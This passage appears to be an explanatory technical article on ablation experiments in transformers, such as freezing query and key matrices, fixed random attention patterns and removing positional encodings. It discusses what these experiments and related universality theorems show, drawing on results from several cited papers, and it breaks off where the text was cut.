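# Freezing and removing transformer components to test what a task depends on

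## What is frozen or removed, and what each test asks

The transformer is the neural-network design behind current large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or other items turned into vectors) and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. Researchers often use architectural ablation to find out which parts of the design a task depends on. They delete a part, replace it with something simpler, or freeze it (keep its numbers fixed while the rest of the network trains), then measure how performance changes.

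In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained a small transformer to make a two-way choice from labelled examples. When they froze its query and key matrices at their random starting values, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 49.6%, about chance. The frozen network's attention pattern could still change with the input, because only the matrices used to compute it were fixed. They take the result to show that the network must learn a similarity measure suited to the task. That may be right, but a solution with random matrices may also exist that this training run missed, or the freeze may have disrupted something else that training relied on.

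### One head and one block

At each token position, the network carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of attention on this picture, which is also useful for seeing what freezing a component affects.

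Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, turns the scores into attention weights, and uses the weights to mix information:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Here $W_Q x_i$ is the query of position $i$, $W_K x_j$ is the key of position $j$, and $d$ is the dimension of both vectors. The middle formula, the softmax, makes the weights from each position positive and sum to one. The table $A$ is the attention pattern for that input. $M$ is the mask, which is causal in most language models, with $M_{ij}=0$ for $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ otherwise, so that a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The small network in the opening result is a bidirectional encoder and has no causal mask.

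The four matrices fall into two pairs. The query and key projections (QK) act only through the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and determine where a head reads from. The value and output projections (OV) act through $W_O W_V$ and determine what the head carries over and where in the stream it puts it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. An important consequence for ablations is that the head's output is a linear function of the stream once $A$ is constant. Any non-linear response to the head's input comes from the dependence of $A$ on $x$.

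A block puts several heads side by side and follows them with a small feed-forward network, the MLP. In the common "pre-norm" layout, which Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, use, with $Z$ standing for the streams of all positions together,

$$Z' = Z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(Z)), \qquad Z^{+} = Z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(Z'))$$

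LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and then multiplies its coordinates by trained gains. (Chaudhry and Gadkari's network normalises after each addition instead.) The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information from one token to another.

Apart from the causal mask, nothing in these equations depends on a token's position, so a positional encoding supplies that information. An additive encoding adds a position vector to each token vector once, before the first layer. A researcher can set the position vectors to zero or freeze them at random values, which still distinguish the positions. A rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key inside every head by an angle proportional to its position, leaving the stream unchanged. The score becomes $x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R_{j-i}W_K x_j$, where the rotation $R$ depends only on the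 distance between the two tokens.

Rotary encodings need queries and keys to act on. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) built MixiT, a transformer that has neither because its attention pattern is a fixed random matrix. They had to give it a trained additive encoding instead of the rotary one their other models used, so any comparison between MixiT and those models changes both the attention and the position encoding.

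### Induction heads

Heads can also work together. The best-known example is the induction head, which relies on another head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* as a possible source of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the input without any change to the weights. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. At "Dalloway", the previous-token head writes into the stream that the preceding token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Dalloway", and its OV part raises the probability that the next token is "Dalloway".

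The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memory of common phrases cannot help. A one-layer network cannot build the circuit because the second head needs the first head's output. An induction head must also attend to different positions for different inputs, which a fixed attention pattern cannot do. This is why so many ablation studies use retrieval tasks.

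### Why frozen QK does not freeze attention

Freezing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ fixes the rule that turns two vectors into a score, but the vectors themselves can still change. A two-dimensional example illustrates how much the scores can change as a result.

Suppose the frozen product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ is the matrix with first row (0, 1) and second row (−1, 0), ignoring scaling, masking and normalisation. The attention score between a query token at (1, 0) and any other token is then that token's second coordinate. A key token at (0, 1) gets a score of 1 and another at (1, 0) gets 0, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If training moves the first key's embedding to (0, 3), its score rises to 3 and the weights become 0.95 and 0.05, although the matrix hasn't changed. If training instead moves the query to (−1, 0) and leaves the keys in place, the original preference reverses and the weights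 become 0.27 and 0.73.

Normalisation complicates this slightly because it undoes changes in a vector's overall length. Training can still change the vector's direction, and it can also adjust the normalisation's gains. For example, a gain of 3 on the second coordinate has the same effect as moving the key.

The frozen matrix still limits what a head can do. With the matrix above, any vector scores exactly zero against itself, whatever training does to the embeddings, so the head can never pick out copies of the current token by giving them a positive score. In a wider network, the usual limit is on which directions each head can use. Chaudhry and Gadkari's model has 128-dimensional vectors and four heads, which leaves 32 dimensions for each head's queries and keys. Freezing QK at random fixes a random set of 32 directions for each head, and the trainable parts have to move the relevant information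 into them. Chaudhry and Gadkari describe the result as a fixed, random similarity kernel. The kernel is fixed for the vectors that enter the head, but the head's similarity score for two tokens can still change throughout training because training can change those vectors.

Coser and colleagues first trained networks to fill in hidden parts of their inputs, then copied selected parameters into fresh networks and trained those to classify CIFAR10, a set of small labelled images in ten classes. Training from scratch gave an accuracy of about 0.50, and copying all the attention matrices gave only 0.53. Copying the normalisation parameters and input embedding as well raised accuracy to 0.71, close to the 0.72 from copying all the parameters. Copying the normalisation parameters, embedding and MLPs without the attention matrices gave 0.50, about the same as training from scratch. Their explanation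 is that a layer's attention pattern depends on the representations entering it as well as on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the copied matrices no longer produce their original patterns when those representations differ from the ones in the first network.

### Three choices, and one name for several experiments

Three choices define an ablation: what the researcher holds fixed, at what value, and when.

The object frozen or removed is either a set of parameters or the attention pattern itself, and the example above shows why this choice matters most. The pattern can still vary with the input when parameters are frozen, but a fixed pattern is the same for every input. The information passed between positions can still vary under a fixed pattern if the value matrix receives the input. On a retrieval task with up to 30 key-value pairs, Dong and colleagues' model with frozen QK reached 97%, while MixiT,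 which has a fixed pattern, reached 11%.

A frozen matrix can keep its random initial values, values from earlier training, or values copied from another run. A fixed attention pattern can be random, uniform, with the same weight on every token in view, or an average over many inputs. A random pattern discards whatever the head has learned, while an average keeps what it has learned about position and discards only its response to the particular input. The average can be taken over the attention weights or over the scores before the softmax. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, compared both kinds of average with random patterns, replacing heads whose patterns varied little from input to input. The choice made little difference when they replaced up to a quarter of all heads. Beyond that, the gaps widened and averaged weights did best.

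The experiments also differ in when they intervene. If attention is frozen before training, the network never learns attention of its own. Li and colleagues make their replacement halfway through training. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) freeze the attention matrices of a trained model and continue training it on much longer texts. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disable induction heads in trained models and do no further training.

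The phrase "frozen attention" is used for at least three of these experiments. Coser and colleagues use it for keeping all four matrices at their random initial values. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses it for keeping every attention parameter at its pretrained value, including the biases and the normalisation of queries and keys. Li and colleagues fix the attention pattern and call their method Selective Attention Freezing. In a single paper, Chaudhry and Gadkari write of freezing "attention weights" both for the version with frozen QK and for the version with all four matrices frozen. "Attention weights" can mean either the trained matrices or the numbers that the softmax produces. Tokui and colleagues warn that "fixed projections do not imply fixed attention maps".

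| Experiment | Held fixed | At what value | When | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and Gadkari, frozen QK | Query and key matrices | Random start | From the start of training | Value and output matrices, MLPs, embeddings; the pattern too |
| Coser and colleagues, frozen attention | All four attention matrices | Random start | From the start of training | MLPs, normalisation, input and output layers; the pattern too |
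| Dong and colleagues, MixiT | The pattern | Random | From the start of training | Value matrices, MLPs, embeddings |
| Li and colleagues | The pattern of selected heads | Average over sample inputs | From halfway through training | Value and output matrices, all other heads, MLPs |
| Tokui and colleagues | All four attention matrices | Pretrained | During continued training | Embeddings, MLPs, normalisation gains; the pattern too |
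| *What Should We Freeze?* | Every attention parameter | Pretrained | During fine-tuning | Feed-forward weights, in whole or in part; the pattern too |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Selected induction heads | Disabled | After training | No parameters |

### History of the method

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the use of ablation in attention research to a reaction in 2019 against explaining models by visualizing attention. Attention patterns form a readable map from token to token, and researchers had treated these maps as explanations after early studies found heads that seemed to link verbs to their objects or pronouns to their referents. Jain and Wallace then showed that very different attention distributions could yield the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that tokens with high attention were often not the ones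 that mattered to the output.

In 2019, Michel and colleagues set the output of each of the 144 attention heads in the language model BERT to zero, one at a time, and found that most heads contributed little. Voita and colleagues used training to identify which heads a model could do without. Later researchers often replaced a head's output with its average over a dataset instead of zero. A zero may be unlike any input the later layers have received before, so a drop in performance may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the loss of the head.

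In a separate line of work, researchers tested how much of attention a model needs. Starting in 2020, they put fixed positional patterns into translation models, and soon after, random or input-independent mixing into other models. In 2022, Hassid and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of pretrained encoders with averages over inputs. Zhong and Andreas later trained only the embedding and output layers of a transformer and left everything between them random, and the model still solved several algorithmic tasks. The frozen-QK experiments build on this work more than on head pruning.

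Olsson and colleagues drew on both lines in 2022 and compared their approach to neuroscience, where researchers can watch a brain develop, disturb it, or study patients with an injury. They altered the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the onset of in-context learning shifted too. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only networks, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models.

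### Two causal questions

Ablating a component before or during training tests whether training can find a solution without it. Ablating a component in a finished network tests whether that particular network uses it. People often describe both as tests of whether a component is "necessary", which is fine if they state the model and training recipe. But the results can differ, because a finished network may use a component that training could have done without, or may not use one that training needed.

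A standard transformer trained on a retrieval task learns its query and key matrices and solves the task. Overwriting those matrices with random numbers after training would almost certainly make the network fail, since everything downstream had adapted to the learned values. But Dong and colleagues found that a network whose query and key matrices are frozen at random values from the start can learn to retrieve nearly as well. The task therefore doesn't require learned query and key matrices under that training recipe, even though a network trained with them comes to depend on them.

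Redundancy produces the opposite case. Kadem and Zheng describe two components that do the same job, so performance drops little when either one is removed but a lot when both are. A researcher who tests heads one by one in a trained model could therefore conclude that none of them matters.

Li and colleagues measured both effects in the same networks because they wanted to choose heads whose patterns they could fix with little loss in performance. They compared several ways of ranking the heads. Ranking by a head's influence on the residual stream better predicted the immediate damage from replacing a single head, but ranking by how little a head's pattern varied between inputs led to a better model after further training. The heads that do the least immediate damage when replaced are therefore not quite the same as those the model can best do without after further training, so a pruning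 study and a retraining study may rank the same heads differently without either being wrong.

Similarly, what a component could do may differ from what it does. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) trained a new attention head on the representations of a frozen BERT and estimated that such a head could recover 28.0 of the 31.2 bits of information about a sentence's grammatical structure. But when they examined the attention weights of BERT's own heads, none strongly resembled a syntax tree. A head of that design could therefore use the information, but it remained unclear whether BERT did, perhaps across several heads.

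A part is sufficient if supplying it restores performance, but this can depend on which other parts are supplied with it. On CIFAR10, Coser and colleagues' attention matrices were close to sufficient only when combined with the embeddings and normalisation they had been trained with.

The fall from 78.3% to 49.6% bears on the first question because it reflects what one optimiser found in 20 epochs when the query and key matrices were random. It is only weak evidence of how the intact network uses its own matrices, which would have to be tested by intervening after training. The optimiser's failure to find a good network with random query and key matrices also doesn't settle whether one exists, which would take a proof.

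## What theory says a transformer can compute without these parts

A proof about a transformer can cover every setting of its trainable weights. Some proofs show that no setting computes a given function, so training cannot help. Others show that a suitable setting exists, without giving a way to find it. The simplest impossibility proofs concern token order.

### Order without a mask or positional encoding

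Take the attention head defined earlier, remove its mask and give it no positional encoding. Then reorder the input, so that position $i$ receives the vector $x'_i = x_{\pi(i)}$ for some permutation $\pi$. A score depends only on the two vectors involved, so $s'_{ij} = s_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$. The softmax divides by a sum over all positions, which reordering leaves unchanged, so $A'_{ij} = A_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ too. The head's new output is

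$$o'_i = W_O \sum_j A_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\, W_V x_{\pi(j)} = W_O \sum_k A_{\pi(i)k}\, W_V x_k = o_{\pi(i)},$$

which is the old output in the new order. MLPs, normalisation and residual additions do the same thing to every position separately, so they commute with reordering as well, and so does a stack of any depth. Mathematicians call this permutation equivariance. If a classifier averages the final vectors over all positions, its answer can't depend on the order of the input.

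Suppose the task is to say whether A came before B, and the test set pairs every sequence with a copy in which A and B are swapped. The two sequences in each pair have opposite answers, but the network gives both the same output, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, whatever its size or training. Without the pairing, equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would not guarantee this. If the "yes" sequences happened to contain more Cs, the network could beat 50% by counting Cs.

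### What the causal mask adds

With a causal mask, position $i$ averages only over positions 1 to $i$, and the proof above no longer goes through. Tsai and colleagues pointed this out in 2019, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes. But a single causal layer is still blind to order in one important case. At the last position $n$, the head computes

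$$o_n = W_O\, \frac{\sum_{j\le n} e^{s_{nj}}\, W_V x_j}{\sum_{j\le n} e^{s_{nj}}},$$

and both sums run over the whole sequence. Rearranging the first $n-1$ tokens leaves them unchanged. The last token has to stay where it is, since it supplies the query and the residual vector, but everything before it arrives as an unordered collection. A one-layer causal network that answers at a final question mark therefore still scores exactly 50% on the paired test.

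A second layer removes the limit. Irie (2025) explains why in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, using the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). After one layer, the vector at position 1 contains information about only a in the first sequence and only b in the second. At position 3, the second layer still receives an unordered collection, but it consists of first-layer outputs, which differ between the two sequences.

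Two layers of uniform attention are enough to tell which of two tokens came first. Suppose the input is A, B, ? and the first layer computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are A and the share that are B. The A shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the B shares are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. At the question mark, a second uniform layer averages these to 11/18 for A and 5/18 for B. If B comes first, the two averages swap, so the network can determine the order by comparing them.

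The prediction of exactly 50% for one causal layer holds only if the classifier takes its answer from the last token. A classifier that averages the layer's outputs over all positions can be sensitive to order, because the output at position 1 depends on which token came first.

### Reading a position from an average

A causal network can also compute each token's position. Many language models begin every input with a special start token. A head whose query matrix is zero attends uniformly, so at position $t$ it gives the start token weight $1/t$. If its value matrix produces 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token, the head outputs $1/t$. An MLP can turn this into $t$, which gives later layers the same information as an additive encoding.

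The difference between the outputs at positions $t$ and $t+1$ is $1/(t(t+1))$, which shrinks quickly, from about 0.17 between positions 2 and 3 to about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. So a network could recover exact positions in principle, but it would need very high precision late in a long text.

A causal transformer doesn't need a start token to encode position either. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analysed a causal network with random weights and no positional encoding. At a typical initialisation the attention scores have a variance of only about 0.008, so the softmax spreads its weight almost evenly. Position $m$ then receives an average of $m$ independent value vectors, whose variance shrinks as $m$ grows. For embeddings of dimension $d$ and initial weights with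 standard deviation $\sigma$, the output variance is $d^2\sigma^4/m$. Without a causal mask, every position averages over the full length $L$, so the variance is $d^2\sigma^4/L$ everywhere and gives no information about position. The derivation assumes that the tokens are all different and random, which is only roughly true of real text.

### When universality needs positional encodings

Both of these signals disappear if every token in the sequence is the same. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) turned this observation into a theorem about universality in *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*. A family of networks is universal for a class of functions if, for every function in the class and every error tolerance, some network in the family approximates the function within that tolerance.

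They consider networks in which position enters only through the attention scores. This covers the causal mask, rotary encodings, and ALiBi, a scheme that lowers the score between two tokens according to their distance. Give such a network the same token at every position, so that the stream holds one vector $v$ throughout. Then every head computes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V v = W_V v,$$

because the weights from each position sum to one. Position can change the weights as much as it likes without changing the result. The MLPs and the residual additions also turn identical vectors into identical vectors, so the output is the same at every position however many layers the network has.

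If the task is to output the position itself, scaled as $i/n$ in a sequence of length $n$, the correct answers run from $1/n$ to 1, but the network outputs the same number at every position. Its error at either the first or last position must be at least $(1-1/n)/2$, which approaches one half for long sequences. Always answering with the midpoint achieves exactly this worst-case error, so the best such network does no better than a constant guess. This holds even if the network is given $n$.

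The theorem does not cover networks with a start token, because their input is no longer constant, so it does not conflict with the $1/t$ example. It also does not cover networks that put position into the values or the residual stream. For the latter, Furuya and colleagues prove that if $i/n$ is attached to each token vector, one causal attention block followed by one MLP can approximate any suitable causal rule, with the same weights at every length. "Causal" means that the output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position.

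The positive theorem requires inputs that vary smoothly along the sequence, as thermometer readings do, and a rule that converges as the readings become more frequent. Furuya and colleagues measured text embeddings and found that they did not vary smoothly. But at any fixed length, the smoothness condition excludes no sequence of bounded vectors, because the permitted jump between neighbours can be made large enough to admit them all.

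Luo and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that transformers with relative encodings inside the softmax cannot approximate some continuous functions, a result that the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) calls surprising. *Vocabulary In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) finds that, for prompts drawn from a finite vocabulary, universality similarly fails without positional encodings and holds with additive ones. *Sessa* (2026) proves that causal transformers with rotary encodings are universal. This doesn't contradict the other results, because the proof begins by giving every position its own absolute code, so position isn't confined to the attention scores.

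Despite these limits, a model without positional encodings can still do some tasks that depend on token order. With two causal layers, for example, it can determine whether A came before B. But it provably can't count the tokens in a run of identical tokens with no start token, because its output after five is the same as its output after fifty.

### When positions cancel

A network can also have positional encodings and lose them to a different ablation. Consider a task with the input $(a, b, =)$, where $a$ and $b$ are permutations of five elements and the network must name their composition $a \circ b$ at the last token. Give the tokens embeddings $e_a$, $e_b$ and $e_=$, add position vectors $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and make attention uniform. With one layer and no normalisation before it, the last token receives

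$$\tfrac{1}{3}\, W_O W_V \big[(e_a + p_1) + (e_b + p_2) + (e_= + p_3)\big].$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ doesn't change the sum, because the position vectors add up to the same constant whichever token each was attached to. The network must therefore give the same answer for $a \circ b$ and $b \circ a$, which are usually different permutations.

How badly would it do? The best possible score follows from a short count, which is original here and not taken from a published source. There are 120 permutations of five elements and so 14,400 ordered pairs. If $a$ and $b$ commute, meaning that $a \circ b = b \circ a$, one answer is right for both orders. Otherwise it is right for at most one of the two. In any finite group, the share of ordered pairs that commute is the number of conjugacy classes divided by the size of the group. Permutations of five elements have 7 classes, one for each way of writing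 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers, so the share is 7/120. The ceiling is

$$\frac{7}{120} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{7}{120}\right) = \frac{1 + 7/120}{2} \approx 53\%.$$

Blind guessing among 120 answers would score 0.8%, so the proof that this network can't solve the task doesn't rule out a score more than sixty times the chance rate. On "did A come before B?" the order-blind ceiling and the chance rate are both 50%, which makes it easy to assume that they are always equal.

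Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, ran almost this experiment, with one layer and uniform attention. Two standard networks with different types of normalisation reached average peak accuracies of 99.1% and 99.7%. The test set was a random 70% of the pairs, and some of these lack their mirror image, which raises the maximum accuracy for an order-blind network to about 67%. Both networks scored far above that, so they must have had access to the order.

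Normalisation before attention could explain this. It divides each vector by its own size, and the size of $e_a + p_1$ generally differs from that of $e_a + p_2$, so the terms no longer cancel. This is a guess, because Yildirim's list of architectural settings omits the positional encoding and the placement of the normalisation. Yildirim also trained versions with every vector in the stream forced to unit length, and these reached only 2.4% and 2.8% under uniform attention. Blindness to order can't explain scores that low, since a fully order-blind network could get about half the answers right. The same versions failed with learned attention too.

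### Random queries and keys

Freezing the query and key matrices is much less restrictive. Dong and colleagues state a theorem that one layer of attention and an MLP, with the queries and keys frozen at random values, can approximate any continuous causal function on a compact domain, meaning a closed and bounded set of input sequences of one fixed length. The approximation is uniform, so the error stays below the chosen tolerance on every input.

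The idea comes from random-feature regression, in which one draws a large number of random non-linear functions of the input, leaves them alone, and trains only the weights used to add them up. Here each head supplies one random feature. For a sequence of vectors $h$, the feature from head $r$ is

$$g_r = h\,\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W^Q_r h)^{\top}(W^K_r h)}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right).$$

The matrices inside each feature are random and fixed, but the feature is a non-linear function of the input because $h$ appears both inside and outside the scores. Trained value matrices then combine the features.

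The proof is short and rests on two earlier results. Yun and colleagues proved that ordinary transformers are universal, and Neufeld and Schmocker proved that universality can carry over from chosen features to randomly drawn ones. The proof as written has gaps. Yun and colleagues studied transformers with many layers, and the proof doesn't show how their result applies to the features of a single layer.

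The formula for $g_r$ also has no positional term, so by the symmetry argument above, the layer's output at the last position cannot depend on the order of earlier tokens. Adding rotary encodings, which Dong and colleagues' trained models use, would not solve the problem of constant sequences. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the input vectors already contain their positions.

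With that assumption, a more direct argument reaches the same conclusion. It starts with a network with learned queries and keys that computes the function well enough. Furuya and colleagues' positive theorem guarantees that a suitable one-layer network exists. The frozen network has a very large number of heads, with query and key matrices drawn from a normal distribution. Each draw has some chance of landing in any given region of possible matrices, so with enough draws the frozen network will almost certainly include a close copy of every learned head. Setting the value matrices of all other heads to zero and copying the remaining weights gives a network that nearly agrees with the learned one on the whole domain, because small changes in the query and key matrices change attention only slightly.

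This also shows that the theorem guarantees little about size. A head in Chaudhry and Gadkari's small model has 8,192 query and key weights. If each random weight independently had a 90% chance of being close enough to its target, all of them would be close enough about once in $10^{375}$ draws. Real networks don't need to work this way, because training can combine many imperfect heads and adjust the embeddings to suit the random matrices. But neither proof gives a useful bound on the number of heads or shows whether gradient descent would find the right weights.

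*What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) studies a simpler case: one attention layer with many heads, frozen random queries and keys, and trained value matrices. The targets are functions of a query vector and an unordered set of key vectors. The paper bounds how far the layer's error exceeds the best achievable with a finite number of heads and training examples. For some natural targets, drawing the random query-key product from a normal distribution with a non-zero mean reduces the number of examples needed. These guarantees don't extend to deep networks or to functions that depend on order.

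### Does fixed random mixing rule anything out?

MixiT's attention pattern is fixed, so each head's output is linear in the input. Dong and colleagues also conclude from this that the network can't approximate non-linear functions, including the one an induction head computes.

That would follow if the network consisted only of attention. But MixiT has trained MLPs, and these are non-linear. Suppose the input is two tokens, each 0 or 1, and a head gives them fixed weights of 0.2 and 0.7. The four possible inputs produce these sums:

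| First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each input has a different sum, so an MLP can map each sum to any output. For example, it can compute whether the two tokens differ, a nonlinear function, by returning 1 for the sums 0.2 and 0.7 and returning 0 for the others. Unequal weights also preserve order, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) have different sums, whereas uniform weights would give both a sum of 0.5.

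The same reasoning works for any finite vocabulary and fixed sequence length. With random weights and embeddings, two different sequences almost never produce the same sum, so a wide enough MLP can compute any function of the sequence. For inputs that vary continuously, a single sum loses information, but enough heads with different random patterns can preserve it. Adding layers doesn't restore the limit, because the extra layers can pass the stream along unchanged. The impossibility claim is therefore false for one layer with a trained MLP and for several. Consistent with this, MixiT reached 100% in Dong and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, which isn't linear either.

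There is still a good reason for a fixed attention pattern to struggle with retrieval. Suppose a causal network reads 30 key-value pairs and then a query. The earlier positions receive no information about the query, and where the last position reads from can't depend on it. The last position must therefore collect enough information to answer a query about any of the 30 pairs, which takes hundreds of bits, and its MLPs must do the lookup. With attention that depends on the input, it can collect just the value it needs, which takes about seven bits. MixiT's 11% on retrieval is therefore evidence that fixed mixing needs a lot of width or training to retrieve, but it doesn't show that retrieval is impossible with fixed mixing.

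### What a theorem licenses

When a theorem predicts that accuracy will fall to chance, the experiment mainly checks the setup. A network with no mask and no positional encoding must score exactly 50% on the paired version of "did A come before B?". If it scores 60%, information about order is getting in, perhaps through a mask that someone forgot to remove or a classifier that treats positions differently. A score of 50% means that the code works as intended, but it adds nothing to what the proof already established about transformers.

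The prediction also has to be a number. The claim "This network cannot compose permutations" is true of the order-blind network above, but it would not fully explain a score of 1%.

A collapse means something different when the ablated network could have computed the function. Chaudhry and Gadkari saw performance fall to chance when they froze the queries and keys. Dong and colleagues' theorem covers causal functions, so it doesn't apply directly to a bidirectional encoder, but the argument about drawing enough random heads works with or without a mask. A frozen network with enough heads could therefore approximate Chaudhry and Gadkari's trained network as closely as desired. The fall must come from the limited size of their frozen network or from how they trained it, and no universality theorem can show which.

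## Training with frozen query and key projections

Two groups have trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer while keeping the query and key matrices frozen at random values. The performance of Chaudhry and Gadkari's model stayed at chance level, but Dong and colleagues' model learned to retrieve almost as well as a standard transformer.

### Classifying points from labelled examples

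In Chaudhry and Gadkari's main task, the network reads 32 labelled points, each a vector of 16 numbers, and must label one more. The points come from two Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Each episode has its own direction $\mu$, a random vector of length 1, and its own shift $k$, a random vector whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 3. Class 1 is centred at $k+\mu$ and class 0 at $k-\mu$. Because $\mu$ and $k$ change with every episode, the network has to infer the classes from the labelled examples.

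Someone who knew $\mu$ and $k$ would compare how likely the query point $x$ is under each class. The logarithm of that ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = -\tfrac12\|x-k-\mu\|^2 + \tfrac12\|x-k+\mu\|^2 = 2\mu^{\top}(x-k),$$

and the best rule answers "class 1" when it is positive. So the network needs two things from the examples, the direction that separates the classes and the shift. The rule is right 84.1% of the time, and Chaudhry and Gadkari measured 84.6% for it in simulation.

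They changed one feature of the set-up at a time and trained each version with three random seeds. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.3 ± 0.3 |
| No positional encoding | 78.2 ± 0.5 |
| Positional encoding frozen at random values | 78.1 ± 0.6 |
| Frozen QK | 49.6 ± 1.3 |
| All four attention matrices frozen | 50.4 ± 0.7 |
| Example labels shuffled | 49.6 ± 1.3 |
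| Points and labels given as separate tokens | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| 10% of example labels flipped | 70.2 ± 11.6 |
| 20% of example labels flipped | 53.3 ± 5.7 |
| More examples per episode | 75.9 ± 4.3 |

The positional results are expected, because the examples form a set and their order carries no information. Shuffling the labels destroys the link between points and classes, so no network could do better than guess. Freezing QK leaves that link intact, but performance still collapses, and Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the network must learn a similarity metric suited to the task. The frozen network also scored 49.7% on its training episodes, so it had failed to learn the task at all, and poor generalisation can't explain the collapse.

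They also trained the intact network on a second task, in which the classes share a centre and differ only in how widely their points spread. The best rule for this task depends on the squared length of $x$. It scored 84.0%, and the network scored 83.0%. They ran none of the ablations on this task, so the frozen-QK result comes only from the first task.

The gap between 78.3% and 84.6% on the first task looks like a shortcoming of the network, and Chaudhry and Gadkari treat it as one. But the ideal rule uses the true $\mu$ and $k$, which the network never sees. With about 16 examples per class, half the difference between the two class averages estimates $\mu$ with an error variance of 1/32 in each coordinate, and their midpoint estimates $k$ with the same error. A short calculation, original here, gives the accuracy of a rule that uses these estimates:

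$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+15/32)(1+1/32)}}\right) \approx 79\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By symmetry, no rule can do appreciably better with 32 examples. The intact network is therefore close to the ceiling, at least for shifts of the size it trained on. With shifts three times as large it scored only 64.7%, although the class-average rule would have been just as accurate as before, so the network had learned something less general.

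### Retrieval with random queries and keys

Dong and colleagues compared four models: a standard transformer, one with frozen query and key projections, one with its MLPs frozen at random values, and MixiT, which uses a fixed random attention pattern. Their scores on the retrieval task were as follows.

| Model | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 100 |
| Frozen QK | 97.0 |
| Frozen MLPs | 100 |
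| MixiT | 11.2 |

Under this recipe, retrieval needs trained MLPs no more than it needs learned query and key matrices. (Whether 11.2% is better than guessing depends on the guessing rule.)

The models ranked differently on memorisation. The standard model memorised the most, and freezing the MLPs reduced memorisation far more than freezing the query and key projections or using a fixed random attention pattern. Freezing the MLPs had not hurt retrieval, so the drop in memorisation is hard to attribute to freezing harming training in general. Dong and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store most of the memorised information, with help from attention.

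They also trained the models on k-hop induction, a task that chains several retrievals. The model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, finds an earlier occurrence of that token, and so on for up to 16 hops. The test set had only 100 sequences, so accuracies measured on it have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

Language modelling is a broader test because it draws on many abilities. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, the standard model reached a loss of 3.05 and the frozen-QK model 3.15 after the same training. These losses correspond to perplexities of 21.1 and 23.3, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The frozen model also trained 23.9% faster because it had fewer weights to update, so a comparison at equal training time might have shown a smaller gap. MixiT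 trained faster still but was clearly worse at predicting text.

Fixed random attention patterns were good enough for several other tasks. MixiT classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with about 93% accuracy and reached 100% on decimal addition in its best configurations. Its accuracy on addition depended heavily on the number of heads. It got only 34.7% with 16 heads, and the search over settings eventually chose 64. Each head supplies a different random pattern, and the MLPs need enough of these patterns. Testing only the 16-head version might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that addition requires learned attention.

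### How a random head can match tokens

Dong and colleagues looked at the attention patterns of their frozen-QK model and found an induction head in the second layer that worked with a previous-token head in the first.

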